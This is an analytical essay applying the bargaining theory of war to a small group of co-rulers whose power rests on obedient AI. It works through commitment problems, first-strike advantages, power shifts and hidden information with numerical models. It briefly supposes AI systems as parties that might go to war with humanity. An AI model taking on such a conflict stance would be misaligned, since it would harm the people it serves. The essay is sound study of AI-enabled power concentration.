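# Why a Few Rulers Empowered by AI Might Fight Each Other, and Which Bargains Could Prevent It

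## The question and the bargaining model of war

The bargaining theory of war, from political science and economics, explains why rivals fight even though war destroys part of what they both want. If they could agree beforehand on roughly the division the war would have produced, they could also share what it would have destroyed, and both would be better off. Rational rivals should therefore settle, so when they fight, something must have prevented a settlement. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gave the theory its standard form and identified three possible obstacles: each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, a promise that would keep the peace may not bind whoever makes it, or what they are fighting over may be impossible to divide.

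Fearon's argument was about states. The question here is how it changes when the rivals are a few people who rule one country together, and AI systems do the work that soldiers, officials and taxpayers did for earlier rulers. These co-rulers jointly hold supreme power, and each commands some means of force. None of them needs the population's support. Which of the three obstacles would still keep them from settling their disputes, and what bargains could overcome it?

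### What mass support did for earlier rulers

A ruler without AI, elected or not, needs other people to fight, produce, pay taxes, and run the government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that dictators need a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. This dependence gives people leverage even where they have no vote. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, notes that soldiers can refuse orders and officials can carry them out so slowly that they fail. People's leverage also depends on weapons. In a familiar story that *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* retells, democracy came back once gunpowder had made large numbers of ordinary men militarily useful, because a knight in a castle could no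 longer count on putting down a peasant revolt.

A ruler's constituency is the group of people whose support the ruler needs and whose interests the ruler must therefore serve. In selectorate theory, set out at length in 2003, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists try to explain rulers' behavior by the size of their constituencies. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who leads, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. A leader stays in power by rewarding that coalition more than a challenger could credibly promise to. When the coalition is small, it is cheaper to do this with bribes and privileges than with general prosperity. Members of a small coalition also tend to stay loyal, because anyone who defects to a challenger has only a slim chance of a place in the challenger's coalition.

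*AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought in April 2025, argues that AI could shrink the winning coalition much further. Rulers currently need military personnel, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society whether or not rulers like it. Sufficiently advanced AI would make it technically feasible to replace all these people with systems that obey one person or a small group. A leader who came to power with human help could then replace those helpers, including the closest allies.

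Forethought's argument applies only if AI becomes far more capable than the systems of early 2025 and governments and armies deploy it widely. Forethought did not expect full automation to come overnight, and it expected pressure to make the systems follow the law as well as the leader. The argument does not require a dramatic seizure of power, however. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher whose interview Qureshi introduces, thinks that elections, courts and the threat of strikes could continue to exist formally but stop having much effect, because nobody would need the voters and strikers any more. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a separate analysis of automation and democracy, also counts the automation of armies among the changes that would favour autocrats disproportionately.

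Supporters might not vanish altogether. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview about autocratic elites, Kaire (2026) suggests that AI may create new ones. In China, his example, one of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state promotes AI firms that share the leader's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. People who owe their success to the leader could become an alternative base of support and give him more room against the established elite. Kaire calls this a suspicion and thinks nobody yet knows how far it goes. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) objects more radically that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty, because an AI system has none of the psychology that makes human subordinates loyal or afraid of punishment, and that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term.

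Both objections have some force. If Kaire is right, each co-ruler keeps a small constituency of engineers and executives, and if the second objection is right, the co-rulers face another danger besides each other. A ruling group with no constituency at all is therefore a limiting case, which is useful because it isolates what happens between the rulers.

What happens between them matters more as everyone else matters less. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, divide the threats to such regimes into external ones, such as mass protest and revolution, and internal ones, such as palace coups or the break-up of the ruling coalition. Take away the population's leverage and the external threats fade. The internal ones stay. They may well get worse, because the thing that keeps an ordinary supporter loyal in selectorate theory is that the leader can do without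 any one of them, and a co-ruler with an armed force of his own is a good deal harder to discard. (That last step is an inference. Selectorate theory was about leaders who need people.)

### Fearon's puzzle

Scholars before Fearon had explained why costly wars keep happening in three ways. Leaders may be irrational. They may be rational but collect the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or they may be rational, take the costs fully into account, and fight anyway. Fearon addressed only the third case, which is the hardest to explain.

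Fearon argued that many of the usual explanations for war do not address the difficulty. The absence of a world government to prevent wars does not explain why anyone would choose force if it is costly. Nor is it enough to say that each side expects to gain more than it loses. Fearon used a small example to show that this can be true and still not explain why a war breaks out.

Two parties have $100 to divide. If they agree on a split, they keep what they agreed to. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. The fight is then worth

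0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30

to each side. Both sides expect to profit from fighting, and yet fighting is a mistake. Every split that gives each side more than $30 beats it for both: $50 and $50, obviously, but also $65 and $35, or in whole dollars anything from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. Together the two expect $60 from the fight and have $100 if they settle. The missing $40 is the cost of fighting, and it is what makes a deal possible. The set of divisions that every side prefers to fighting is the bargaining range.

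An explanation of a war therefore has to show why two parties failed to reach or keep a deal when a range of deals would have been better for both than fighting, not only why someone wanted to fight.

### The model for co-rulers

Open conflict between co-rulers corresponds to war between states. It means a costly attempt by one co-ruler to remove or disarm another by force. Coups, purges and even bloodless arrests at gunpoint count, because force decides the outcome. Quarrels over budgets, manoeuvring for appointments and resignations accepted in exchange for a pension are forms of bargaining, as are threats that nobody has carried out. Repression of the general population counts only when one co-ruler uses it against another.

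The example needs only two symbols to become general. Let *p* be ruler A's chance of winning a fight with ruler B, and let *d* be the share of the prize that fighting destroys. The prize is whatever they share by ruling together: revenue, territory, computing power, command over policy. Give it a value of 1. After a fight only 1 − *d* is left and the winner takes all of it, so fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. If A's share under a peaceful deal is *x*, both prefer the deal when

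*p*(1 − *d*) < *x* < 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

In Fearon's example *p* is 0.5, and since the two sides together lose $40 out of $100, *d* is 0.4. The condition becomes 0.3 < *x* < 0.7, the same $30 and $70 as before. (Fearon has each side pay a fixed cost, win or lose. Here the loss comes out of the prize. At even odds the two versions give the same range, and at other odds they give slightly different ones.)

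The upper limit minus the lower limit is exactly *d*, whatever the value of *p*. With *d* at 0.4, the range runs from 0.48 to 0.88 if A is much stronger (*p* = 0.8), and from 0.57 to 0.97 if A is nearly certain to win (*p* = 0.95). Inequality between the rulers moves the range without changing its width, so a weak co-ruler has to accept less but has no reason to expect a fight merely for being weak. The range narrows when fighting destroys less. With *d* at 0.05 and even odds, the only deals that work give A between 0.475 and 0.525, and a fairly small misjudgement on either side is enough to miss them.

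Nobody has measured *d* for rulers like these, and there are reasons to expect either a low or a high value. It covers only losses that the rulers themselves feel. Even a callous king was worse off when his army died, because he lost taxpayers and supporters. Co-rulers who need neither might lose very little that they care about in a fight that devastated the population, provided that the machines and power stations survived. This is close to the second of the three kinds of answer, in which leaders enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the harm. Fearon put that one aside in a footnote, though he thought it very important in practice. A larger prize also lowers *d* for the same damage, since $40 is 0.4 of $100 but only 0.01 of $4,000. On the other hand, the co-rulers would be fighting with the things they were fighting over, so *d* could be very high if the automated army and the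 computing centres are most of the prize and the fight wrecks them.

### What the model assumes

Fearon needed three substantive assumptions for his result, and he thought none of them especially strong.

The parties must know that there is some true probability *p* that one of them would win. They may disagree about its value, but if they are rational, they know that their differing estimates cannot both be right, and hence that a deal better than fighting must exist.

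The rulers must also be neutral or averse to risk, meaning that they like a certain half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Risk aversion widens the range of splits that both prefer to fighting, and can create one even where fighting destroys nothing. Suppose each ruler values a share at its square root, so that half the prize is worth about 0.71 of the whole. A costless fight at even odds is then worth 0.5 to each, the same as a certain quarter of the prize, and both would prefer any split between 25 and 75 per cent. Fearon compared a leader who likes such gambles to a compulsive gambler, and could think of hardly any, with Hitler as a possible exception. It is less clear that co-rulers would be so cautious. The loser of a purge may be killed, which ought to make anyone careful. But people who share supreme power may have got there by taking large risks that happened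 to pay off, and may wrongly expect future risks to pay off too.

The last of the three is that the prize divides finely enough for some feasible split to fall within the range.

The model treats each party as a single mind with a single set of interests. This is a crude picture of a state, and Fearon remarked that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been a more accurate name for his subject. It fits one person commanding obedient machines much better, so in this respect the model may suit co-rulers better than it suits the countries it was made for. The example also covers only a single moment, with one prize, two parties and a fixed *p*. Co-rulers would have to live with each other afterwards, their strengths would change, and with three or more of them, any two could join against a third.

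### Three causes of conflict

Given a bargaining range, rational rivals can fail to settle for three reasons.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not. If both parties in the $100 example feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both. They could in principle resolve this by sharing what they know, which is why Fearon insisted that ignorance alone does not explain war. But each has a reason to lie, because the party that looks stronger gets the better deal, so neither can believe what the other says.

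A commitment problem arises when a deal that all sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when nobody is misinformed. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives a simple example in which one country expects another to become much stronger soon and is tempted to attack while it still can. The rising country could promise to stay weak, or to pay compensation once it is strong, and both countries would be better off if the promise held. But once it is strong, nothing forces it to pay. One source of commitment problems is a power shift like this, which is a change over time in each side's chance of winning. The political scientist Robert Powell worked out how large the shift must be, relative to the cost of fighting, to cause the problem. Another source is a first-strike advantage, which is a better chance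 of winning for whoever attacks first.

An indivisible stake must go entirely to one side. If fighting would harm both sides little, there may be no outcome that both prefer to fighting. Fearon accepted this logic but doubted that it explained much, since rivals can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. His example of a stake that resists division was which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, which closely resembles the question of which co-ruler should end up in charge.

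### How close the existing work comes

No published work seems to apply this theory directly to a few co-rulers whose power depends on AI. Applying it to them means inferring from related work, which usually covers either such rulers or AI, but not both.

*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three rulers who share the spoils of office in proportion to their power. Any of them may attack, alone or with an ally, and whoever loses is eliminated and gets nothing. Most starting distributions of power are unstable, and when only two rulers remain, they fight except in a knife-edge case. This result should not be read as a forecast for rulers who can bargain, because in the model fighting destroys nothing and side payments are ruled out. For example, if the two remaining rulers hold 60 and 40 per cent of the power, the stronger wins with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about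 0.69, on one reasonable setting of the model, in which a lead in power counts more than proportionally. He attacks because peace would give him only 0.60 of the spoils. He would gain nothing by attacking if the weaker ruler could raise his share to 0.69. Even at the old shares, he would do worse by attacking if fighting destroyed more than about 13 per cent of the spoils. The model also has no AI in it, and the rulers' relative power never changes of its own accord, so it omits the cause of preventive war in Fearon's and Powell's work.

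Writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, have mostly applied the theory to states. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney argues that both of Fearon's main causes of war, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. By contrast, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of such a war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state trying to preserve its own AGI monopoly is more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a rival's monopoly.

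In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that AGI will not free nuclear powers from their vulnerability to each other. A defender has too many ways to hide, disperse and duplicate its weapons for an attacker to be confident that a first strike would disarm it. This argument may not apply to two people who govern the same country and whose forces share bases and networks, because each might not have anything like a secure nuclear arsenal.

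Other work considers AI systems as parties themselves. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects information failures and commitment problems to be especially likely between AI and humanity, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, AIs might bargain over issues such as how to allocate computing power among stakeholders, which co-rulers would also have to settle.

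An informal forum post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, considers this setting, in which several people each command an obedient AGI. It describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. If that description is right, the co-rulers would face a first-strike commitment problem, because each would do better if all held back, but none could count on the others to do so.

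## Theory: promises that co-rulers cannot make binding

Two co-rulers can agree exactly on how strong each of them is and still end up fighting, if the deal that would keep the peace rests on a promise that one of them will later want to break. Ordinary people in that position sign a contract and leave enforcement to the courts. Co-rulers command the courts and the police themselves, so nobody stands above them to hold either one to his word. (An AI system might conceivably do it. Suppose for now that none does.)

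Fearon's argument applied to states because they, too, have nobody above them. The most general version of the theory draws as much on domestic politics as on war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, drew on earlier models of coups, transitions to democracy, long civil wars, and governments that use bureaucracy to stop their successors from undoing a policy. He found the same mechanism in all of them and in preventive war. The parties want to divide a stream of benefits but cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Each can use force, or some other kind of power, to secure a share, but doing so destroys some of the benefits. The share that each could secure also changes over time.

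Co-rulers fit this description about as well as states do. Powell's condition for war depends on how much a fight would destroy and how quickly the rulers' relative strength would change, and technology determines both.

### How large a shift leads to war

In the $100 example the prize arrived once. Suppose instead that a prize worth 1 arrives every year, and that the rulers value next year's prize at δ times this year's. If δ is 0.9, receiving the prize every year for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 10. Ruler A is getting stronger, and both rulers know that A's chance of winning a fight is *p* this year and will be *p* + Δ from next year on.

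Ruler B is now as strong as he will ever be. If he fights this year, he wins with probability 1 − *p* and then enjoys the whole stream, less the share *d* that the fight destroyed. Fighting is therefore worth

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) / (1 − δ)

to him. To keep the peace, A has to offer at least as much. This year A can give B everything, which is worth 1. But from next year on A could get (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ) by fighting, and will not settle for less, whatever A promised earlier. B can count only on what is left of the stream, and has to discount it because it starts a year from now. The best peaceful offer that B has any reason to believe is worth

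1 + δ[1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*)] / (1 − δ).

B attacks if fighting is worth more than this. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and rearranging turns that into

(1 − *d*)[δ(*p* + Δ) − *p*] > *d*.

On the right is the surplus that peace saves each year. On the left is the growth in what A can secure by force, with next year's figure discounted. So war follows when the shift in power is larger than the surplus. If the rulers are very patient, δ is close to 1 and the condition shrinks to

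Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The largest jump that will not provoke an attack is then *d*/(1 − *d*). If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, this limit is 0.25, so A's chance of winning could rise from 50 to 75 per cent without an attack. If fighting destroys a twentieth, the limit is about 0.05, and a rise from 50 to 56 per cent would be too much. If fighting destroys half the prize or more, no jump is large enough to provoke an attack, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1. For patient rulers, the limit does not depend on the starting value of *p*.

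A numerical example shows how wasteful the outcome is. Suppose *d* is 0.1, δ is 0.9, and A's chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.8. Fighting now is worth 4.5 to B. The best offer he can believe is worth 3.52, with 1 coming this year and 2.52 from all later years. That would leave A with 6.48, compared with 4.5 from a fight, so A could give up another 1 to keep the peace and still do better than by fighting. But that extra 1 would have to come out of later years, when A will no longer have any reason to give it up.

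### The ruler who is losing ground

B attacks in this example although A has no plan to attack him. As Fearon put it, a declining power goes to war because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. In his example, the 1991 war over Kuwait, Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated the Gulf's oil could have driven a much harder bargain over that oil. A co-ruler whose rival's AI systems are about to pull ahead would be in a similar position. Even if he did not fear arrest, he might foresee having to settle next year's budget, and every later one, on worse terms.

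This motive has played a large part in wars between states, though perhaps not the leading one. Fearon quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, but Fearon was more cautious about 1914. In his reading, German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. Yet when the crisis began, the Germans also hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon concluded that fear of decline made them more willing to gamble but did not cause the war by itself.

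Several writers expect competition over advanced AI to recreate this situation on a larger scale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a country that alone has superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and warns that the prospect of a rival gaining this advantage may drive some leaders to preventive action. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses this danger to argue against racing at all. If superintelligence is worth racing for, a state that races risks war unless it can hide the work or its rivals either don't grasp the stakes or think they can win the race themselves. Miles Brundage, in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, adds that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thinking, whereas AI could transform the situation within weeks or months.

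Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give three reasons why a state might not attack a rival's AI programme: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. Even so, they think either country might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other side's AI were plainly improving itself at runaway speed. Estimates differ enormously, and Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end and Burdette and Demelash at the low end.

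Most of these reasons for doubt weaken when the rivals govern the same country. People who owe their power to AI will not dismiss it as science fiction. They may not need to destroy a rival's programme if they can arrest the person who controls it, and that person may have no nuclear weapons of his own. A close race could still keep them from fighting, because a co-ruler who thinks he is as likely as his partner to pull ahead expects no decline on average, and so has no preventive reason to attack.

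Uncertainty about whether the breakthrough will happen would also help for a while. In the patient case only the expected jump matters, so a one-in-five chance that A's odds will rise from 0.5 to 1 is equivalent to a certain rise of 0.1. Rulers with a *d* of 0.1 could tolerate that, since their limit is 0.11. The danger comes when B learns that the jump to 1 is coming.

A could try to reassure B by putting something valuable at risk. Patell and Guest, who ask how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, find this difficult for two reasons. First, a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to someone whom AI has made vastly richer and stronger, so even an aggressive ruler could accept it, wait, and then break the promise. Second, intentions change, either because new people take over or because the same people want more once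 they can have it. The second problem could be milder among co-rulers if the same few individuals stay in power for decades. The first is at least as bad among co-rulers, because it comes from the size of the prize.

Fearon identified one possible solution. The rising side may gain by giving away part of its new strength. He interpreted the European powers' practice of "compensation", in which a state that had won territory let others make matching gains, as a way to remove the motive for preventive war. This works only if the source of strength can be transferred reliably, and that source may also be what the two rulers are quarrelling over.

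### First strikes

Fearon illustrates the first-strike problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather leave each other alone than have an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may still fail to keep the peace. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help either. People cooperate in many repeated games because they can punish a cheat later, but a gunslinger who trusts the wrong man may be killed before he can retaliate.

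To put numbers on it, let A win with probability *p* + *f* when A attacks first and *p* − *f* when B does. To refrain from attacking, A needs a share of at least (*p* + *f*)(1 − *d*), and B needs at least (1 − *p* + *f*)(1 − *d*). Together they need (1 + 2*f*)(1 − *d*), and there is only 1 to share. No division satisfies both if

2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

This is the earlier condition for patient rulers, with 2*f* in place of Δ. Powell explained that the two conditions are alike because someone who negotiates when he could have attacked gives his rival the chance to strike first, and so shifts power against himself. If the odds are otherwise even and *d* is 0.2, peace can survive as long as surprise raises the attacker's chance of winning to no more than 62.5 per cent. If *d* is 0.05, the limit is about 52.6 per cent.

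Fearon doubted that this problem often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons before that July. He thought first-strike advantages were more likely to narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems worse. He also noted that the commitment problem arises only if attacking first improves a side's odds of winning. If it only reduces the attacker's losses, the range narrows but the problem does not arise. Weapons that make total defeat more likely for either side may even discourage war.

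His reassurance about 1914 depends on technology staying the same. Today's co-rulers have shown that they can live with the current advantage of surprise, but a new tool for breaking into a partner's command system could suddenly change that, and surprise presumably matters more in a coup than between armies on a frontier. A mistaken belief might be enough to start a fight, since Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

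Brundage describes a different danger, a "flash war" in which automated forces react to each other so fast that they do great harm before any human understands what is happening. He compares it to the stock market's 2010 flash crash. This would not be a commitment problem, because neither ruler would have chosen to break a promise. But two rulers who have handed their defences to machines might have very little time to bargain.

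### When the stake is control of the AI

Some of the things rulers bargain over are sources of strength, so conceding them weakens a ruler in later negotiations. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. According to Fearon, one of Finland's main reasons for refusing was that it could not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more.

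Fearon later showed, in a model that Powell retells, that a ruler can sometimes safely appease a rival in this way. As long as small concessions change the odds only slightly, the rulers never fight. The stronger one takes a slice at a time, each leaving the other indifferent between giving way and fighting, and the other gives way every time. War requires a concession that suddenly changes the odds, such as giving up a mountain pass. How large the change must be depends on who dictates the terms. If the dissatisfied side also makes the take-it-or-leave-it offers, a sudden change of any size can be enough to cause war when both sides are very patient. If the conceding side makes the offers, it keeps more of the surplus from peace, so the change must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), the same limit as before.

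Powell thought jumps of that size rather implausible for territory. For AI systems they seem quite plausible, though nobody has tested this. Co-rulers can hand over computing power a few machines at a time, and could therefore trade it more or less peacefully, even if the weaker one slowly loses all of it. The credentials that command an automated army are a different matter, because half a password commands nothing. Whoever obtains them might go from an even chance of winning to near certainty in an afternoon. (Powell regarded stakes that cannot be divided as commitment problems too, since rivals could draw lots for them if they could trust the loser to accept the result.)

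### The cost of standing guard

The arguments so far count the cost of fighting but not the cost of preparing for it. Powell also showed that when rivals must pay for their defences every year, war can break out without any shift in power. He quoted a 1953 letter by President Eisenhower about deterring the Soviet Union. Eisenhower seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but feared that paying for it indefinitely would "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

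Suppose two patient co-rulers each control half the revenue, and each has to spend 6 per cent of the total on guarding against the other. Peace leaves each of them 0.44 a year. A fight at even odds that destroys a tenth of the prize is worth 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, to each, because the winner no longer has anyone to guard against, so both would rather fight. In general, at least one ruler prefers war when the combined yearly cost of guarding is greater than *d*, the share of the prize that war destroys. A lower guarding cost is enough if he can improve his odds by arming for a surprise attack. Both would be better off if they disarmed, but neither could rely on the other to do so.

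AI could raise or lower this cost. Automated guards may be cheap, and a ruler would need much of what they do anyway to defend against foreign enemies. But two rulers who each fear that the other will get ahead might devote a large share of the country's computing power to watching each other. The saving from victory also depends on how many rulers there are, because with three, removing one still leaves another to guard against.

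### Would a slower shift help?

A slower shift gives A more time to compensate B before A becomes strong enough to take the compensation back. In the earlier case, *d* is 0.1 and A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If that rise happens in three yearly steps of 0.1 instead of one jump, A can give B the entire prize for three years instead of one before A is strong enough to insist on 72 per cent of it (0.8 × 0.9). The table compares what B gets by fighting immediately with the best that A can credibly offer.

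| δ | B fights now | Best peaceful offer, one jump | Best peaceful offer, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4.50 | 3.52 | 4.75 |
| 0.95 | 9.00 | 6.32 | 7.65 |
| 0.99 | 45.00 | 28.72 | 30.14 |

When δ is 0.9, the single jump leads to war but the three steps allow peace. Above about 0.914, the steps also lead to war, because two or three good years do little to compensate someone who gives the distant future almost full weight.

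The simple rule for patient rulers is misleading here if applied to each step separately. Each step of 0.1 is below the limit of 0.11, so none would cause a war alone. But B looks ahead and adds them up. Krainin (2015) concluded more generally that relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist. He also found that the war may come only after a delay. If A's breakthrough is known to be three years off, for example, B can keep his present share for now and attack just before it, so a few years of peace are weak evidence that war has been avoided.

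Whether peace is possible therefore depends on how long the whole rise takes compared with how far ahead the rulers look. For a steady rise from 0.5 to 0.8 with *d* at 0.1, peace is possible only if the rulers discount the end of the rise by about 24 per cent or more. A ruler who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year reaches that point after a little over five years, and one who discounts at 2 per cent reaches it after about thirteen. Brundage's weeks or months would be far too short. The calculation also favours peace, because it assumes that A gives up the entire prize for the whole period and that B accepts A's growth in the meantime.

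### Whether AI makes fighting cheap or ruinous

Nearly everything above depends on *d*. A common argument for a low value is that one side could use AI to paralyse the other without destroying much. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers it possible that superintelligence will give whoever gets it first a weapon that overrides cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems. Using such a weapon against a co-ruler would waste even less, because an automated force might be intact and working for its new owner the next day, whereas human soldiers who lose a civil war may be dead, bitter or in exile.

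The case for a high *d* starts from the fact that AI systems are hard to disable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify a war. If co-rulers had spread their systems that widely, a fight between them would be long and would destroy much of the prize. This argument is weaker against an attacker who targets people and passwords, because he has only one country to search and may have helped build the systems.

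An attacker will choose a less destructive method than all-out war if he can, but he cannot be sure that it won't escalate. Suppose a seizure of control would destroy 2 per cent of the prize if it went to plan, but has a 30 per cent chance of turning into a long fight that destroys half. If the odds of winning are the same either way, the expected loss is about 16 per cent, and peace can survive a jump of nearly 0.2 rather than only 0.02. A moderate risk of escalation therefore does much to keep the peace, provided that the attacker judges it honestly, which people planning coups may not do.

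A low *d* seems somewhat more likely when the two rulers' systems share networks and buildings, and a high *d* when their forces are separate, dispersed and well hidden, but there is not yet enough evidence to be sure.

### What losing constituencies changes

Powell's condition contains no term for popular support, so a ruler's promises do not become binding merely because he has stopped needing soldiers and taxpayers. What the loss of constituencies can do is alter the quantities in the condition, and it mostly alters them for the worse. It lowers *d*, because the rulers stop feeling harm to people they do not need. It probably raises δ, since a ruler who fears no uprising can expect to enjoy his share for longer. Patience usually helps people to cooperate, but here it makes the future more worth fighting for. It may also make Δ larger. A ruler has to recruit, train and win over a human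 army, whereas he can copy a better AI system across all his forces at once. (Human armies can also change sides in a day, as many deposed rulers have found out, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks.)

Constituencies also helped make rulers' promises more believable. An audience cost is the penalty that supporters impose on a leader for going back on a public threat or promise. A ruler who needs nobody's support faces no such penalty. Its absence may not matter much. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to gain by it. They add that states hold each other to their word through repeated dealings, which works only if the injured party can still respond. A third co-ruler could serve as the audience, but only while he is strong enough for the promise-breaker to care what he thinks.

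Losing constituencies helps in one respect. Powell showed that a leader may refuse a good settlement because fighting would strengthen his hold over his own side. Suppose a leader has a rival within his own camp, and whichever of them heads the camp keeps nine-tenths of what it gets and pays the other a tenth. The leader has a 60 per cent chance of staying in charge if he settles and 90 per cent if he fights and wins. With *p* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.1, he would need at least 64 per cent of the prize to settle, but the other side would concede no more than 55 per cent. A co-ruler who commands only obedient machines has no such rival and would settle for 45 per cent, which removes this source of conflict at least until the engineers who maintain the machines become a faction.

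That gain seems smaller than the losses. Without an enforcer, the commitment problem remains when constituencies disappear and probably gets worse, most of all where one ruler can seize the other's systems intact. The exception would be rulers whose forces are so hard to disable that a fight would destroy half of what they own. No shift in power, however large or sudden, would then make a preventive attack worthwhile.

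## Theory: hidden strength and hidden intentions

Even if the co-rulers could make binding deals, they might still fight if one of them did not know how strong the other was or how much he was prepared to risk. Telling each other the truth would solve this, but as Fearon pointed out, rivals have a reason to exaggerate their strength. They may also have reasons to hide their strength or their willingness to fight, such as keeping the advantage of surprise or avoiding looking like the aggressor.

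Both motives were at work in July 1914. After German leaders secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures. The warning was sincere, but the German secretary of state had dismissed such warnings three days earlier, when he predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Because the German chancellor did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, he concealed how firmly he supported Austria and avoided asking the British directly what they would do.

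### The gamble behind a low offer

Let ruler A's chance of winning, *p*, be either 0.4 or 0.7. Only A knows which. A fight destroys a tenth of the prize, so a weak A expects 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 from fighting, and a strong A expects 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. B makes one offer, and A either accepts it or attacks.

If B offers 0.63, A accepts whether he is weak or strong, and B keeps 0.37. If B offers 0.36, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.64, but a strong A attacks, which leaves B with an expected 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Let *q* be the probability, in B's estimate, that A is strong. The low offer is then worth

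0.64(1 − *q*) + 0.27*q* = 0.64 − 0.37*q*

to B. That is more than 0.37 as long as *q* is below 0.27/0.37, or about 0.73, so B makes the low offer unless he is at least 73 per cent sure that A is strong. If he thinks the odds are even, the low offer is worth 0.455 to him, and half the time it leads to war. Powell describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. B has not made a mistake. He accepts a known chance of war because a weak A would settle for so much less.

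B becomes more careful as fighting becomes more destructive, but he may still risk war by making the low offer. If *d* were 0.02, he would make it unless he was at least 94 per cent sure that A was strong. If *d* were 0.5, he would still make it if he put that chance below 23 per cent. At that level of destruction no power shift could provoke a preventive attack, but hidden strength could still lead to war.

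A strong A wants B to know it is strong, but saying so achieves nothing, because a weak A would say the same to get 0.63 instead of 0.36. Fearon concluded that a message has to be costly to be believed, and listed five common ways to make it costly: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making it politically damaging at home to back down. But the signal also has to be more costly for a bluffer. In the example, a strong A gains at most 0.1 from being believed, since that is all that peace saves, while a weak A gains at least 0.27. If the signal were equally costly for both, the weak A would have more reason to send it. Actions that create a real danger of war can work better, because a ruler who expects to do well in a fight is less afraid of them. The rulers may therefore have to risk war to learn what they need to know to reach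 a peaceful bargain.

### Better ways of negotiating

So far B has made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Perhaps a mediator, or several rounds of talks, would do better. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, found a way to test every possible negotiating procedure at once. An imaginary clerk could reproduce the results of any procedure by asking each side what it knows and then announcing the terms. Neither side would have any reason to lie to this clerk. If no such clerk can guarantee peace, no form of negotiation can.

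In the example, a clerk who always kept the peace would have to give a weak A and a strong A the same share, or the weak one would claim to be strong. That share must be at least 0.63, or the strong one would fight, so B would get at most 0.37. But if B thinks A is equally likely to be weak or strong, A's average chance of winning is 0.55, and B can expect 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 by fighting, so he would refuse. No procedure can guarantee peace here as long as either ruler can reject the result.

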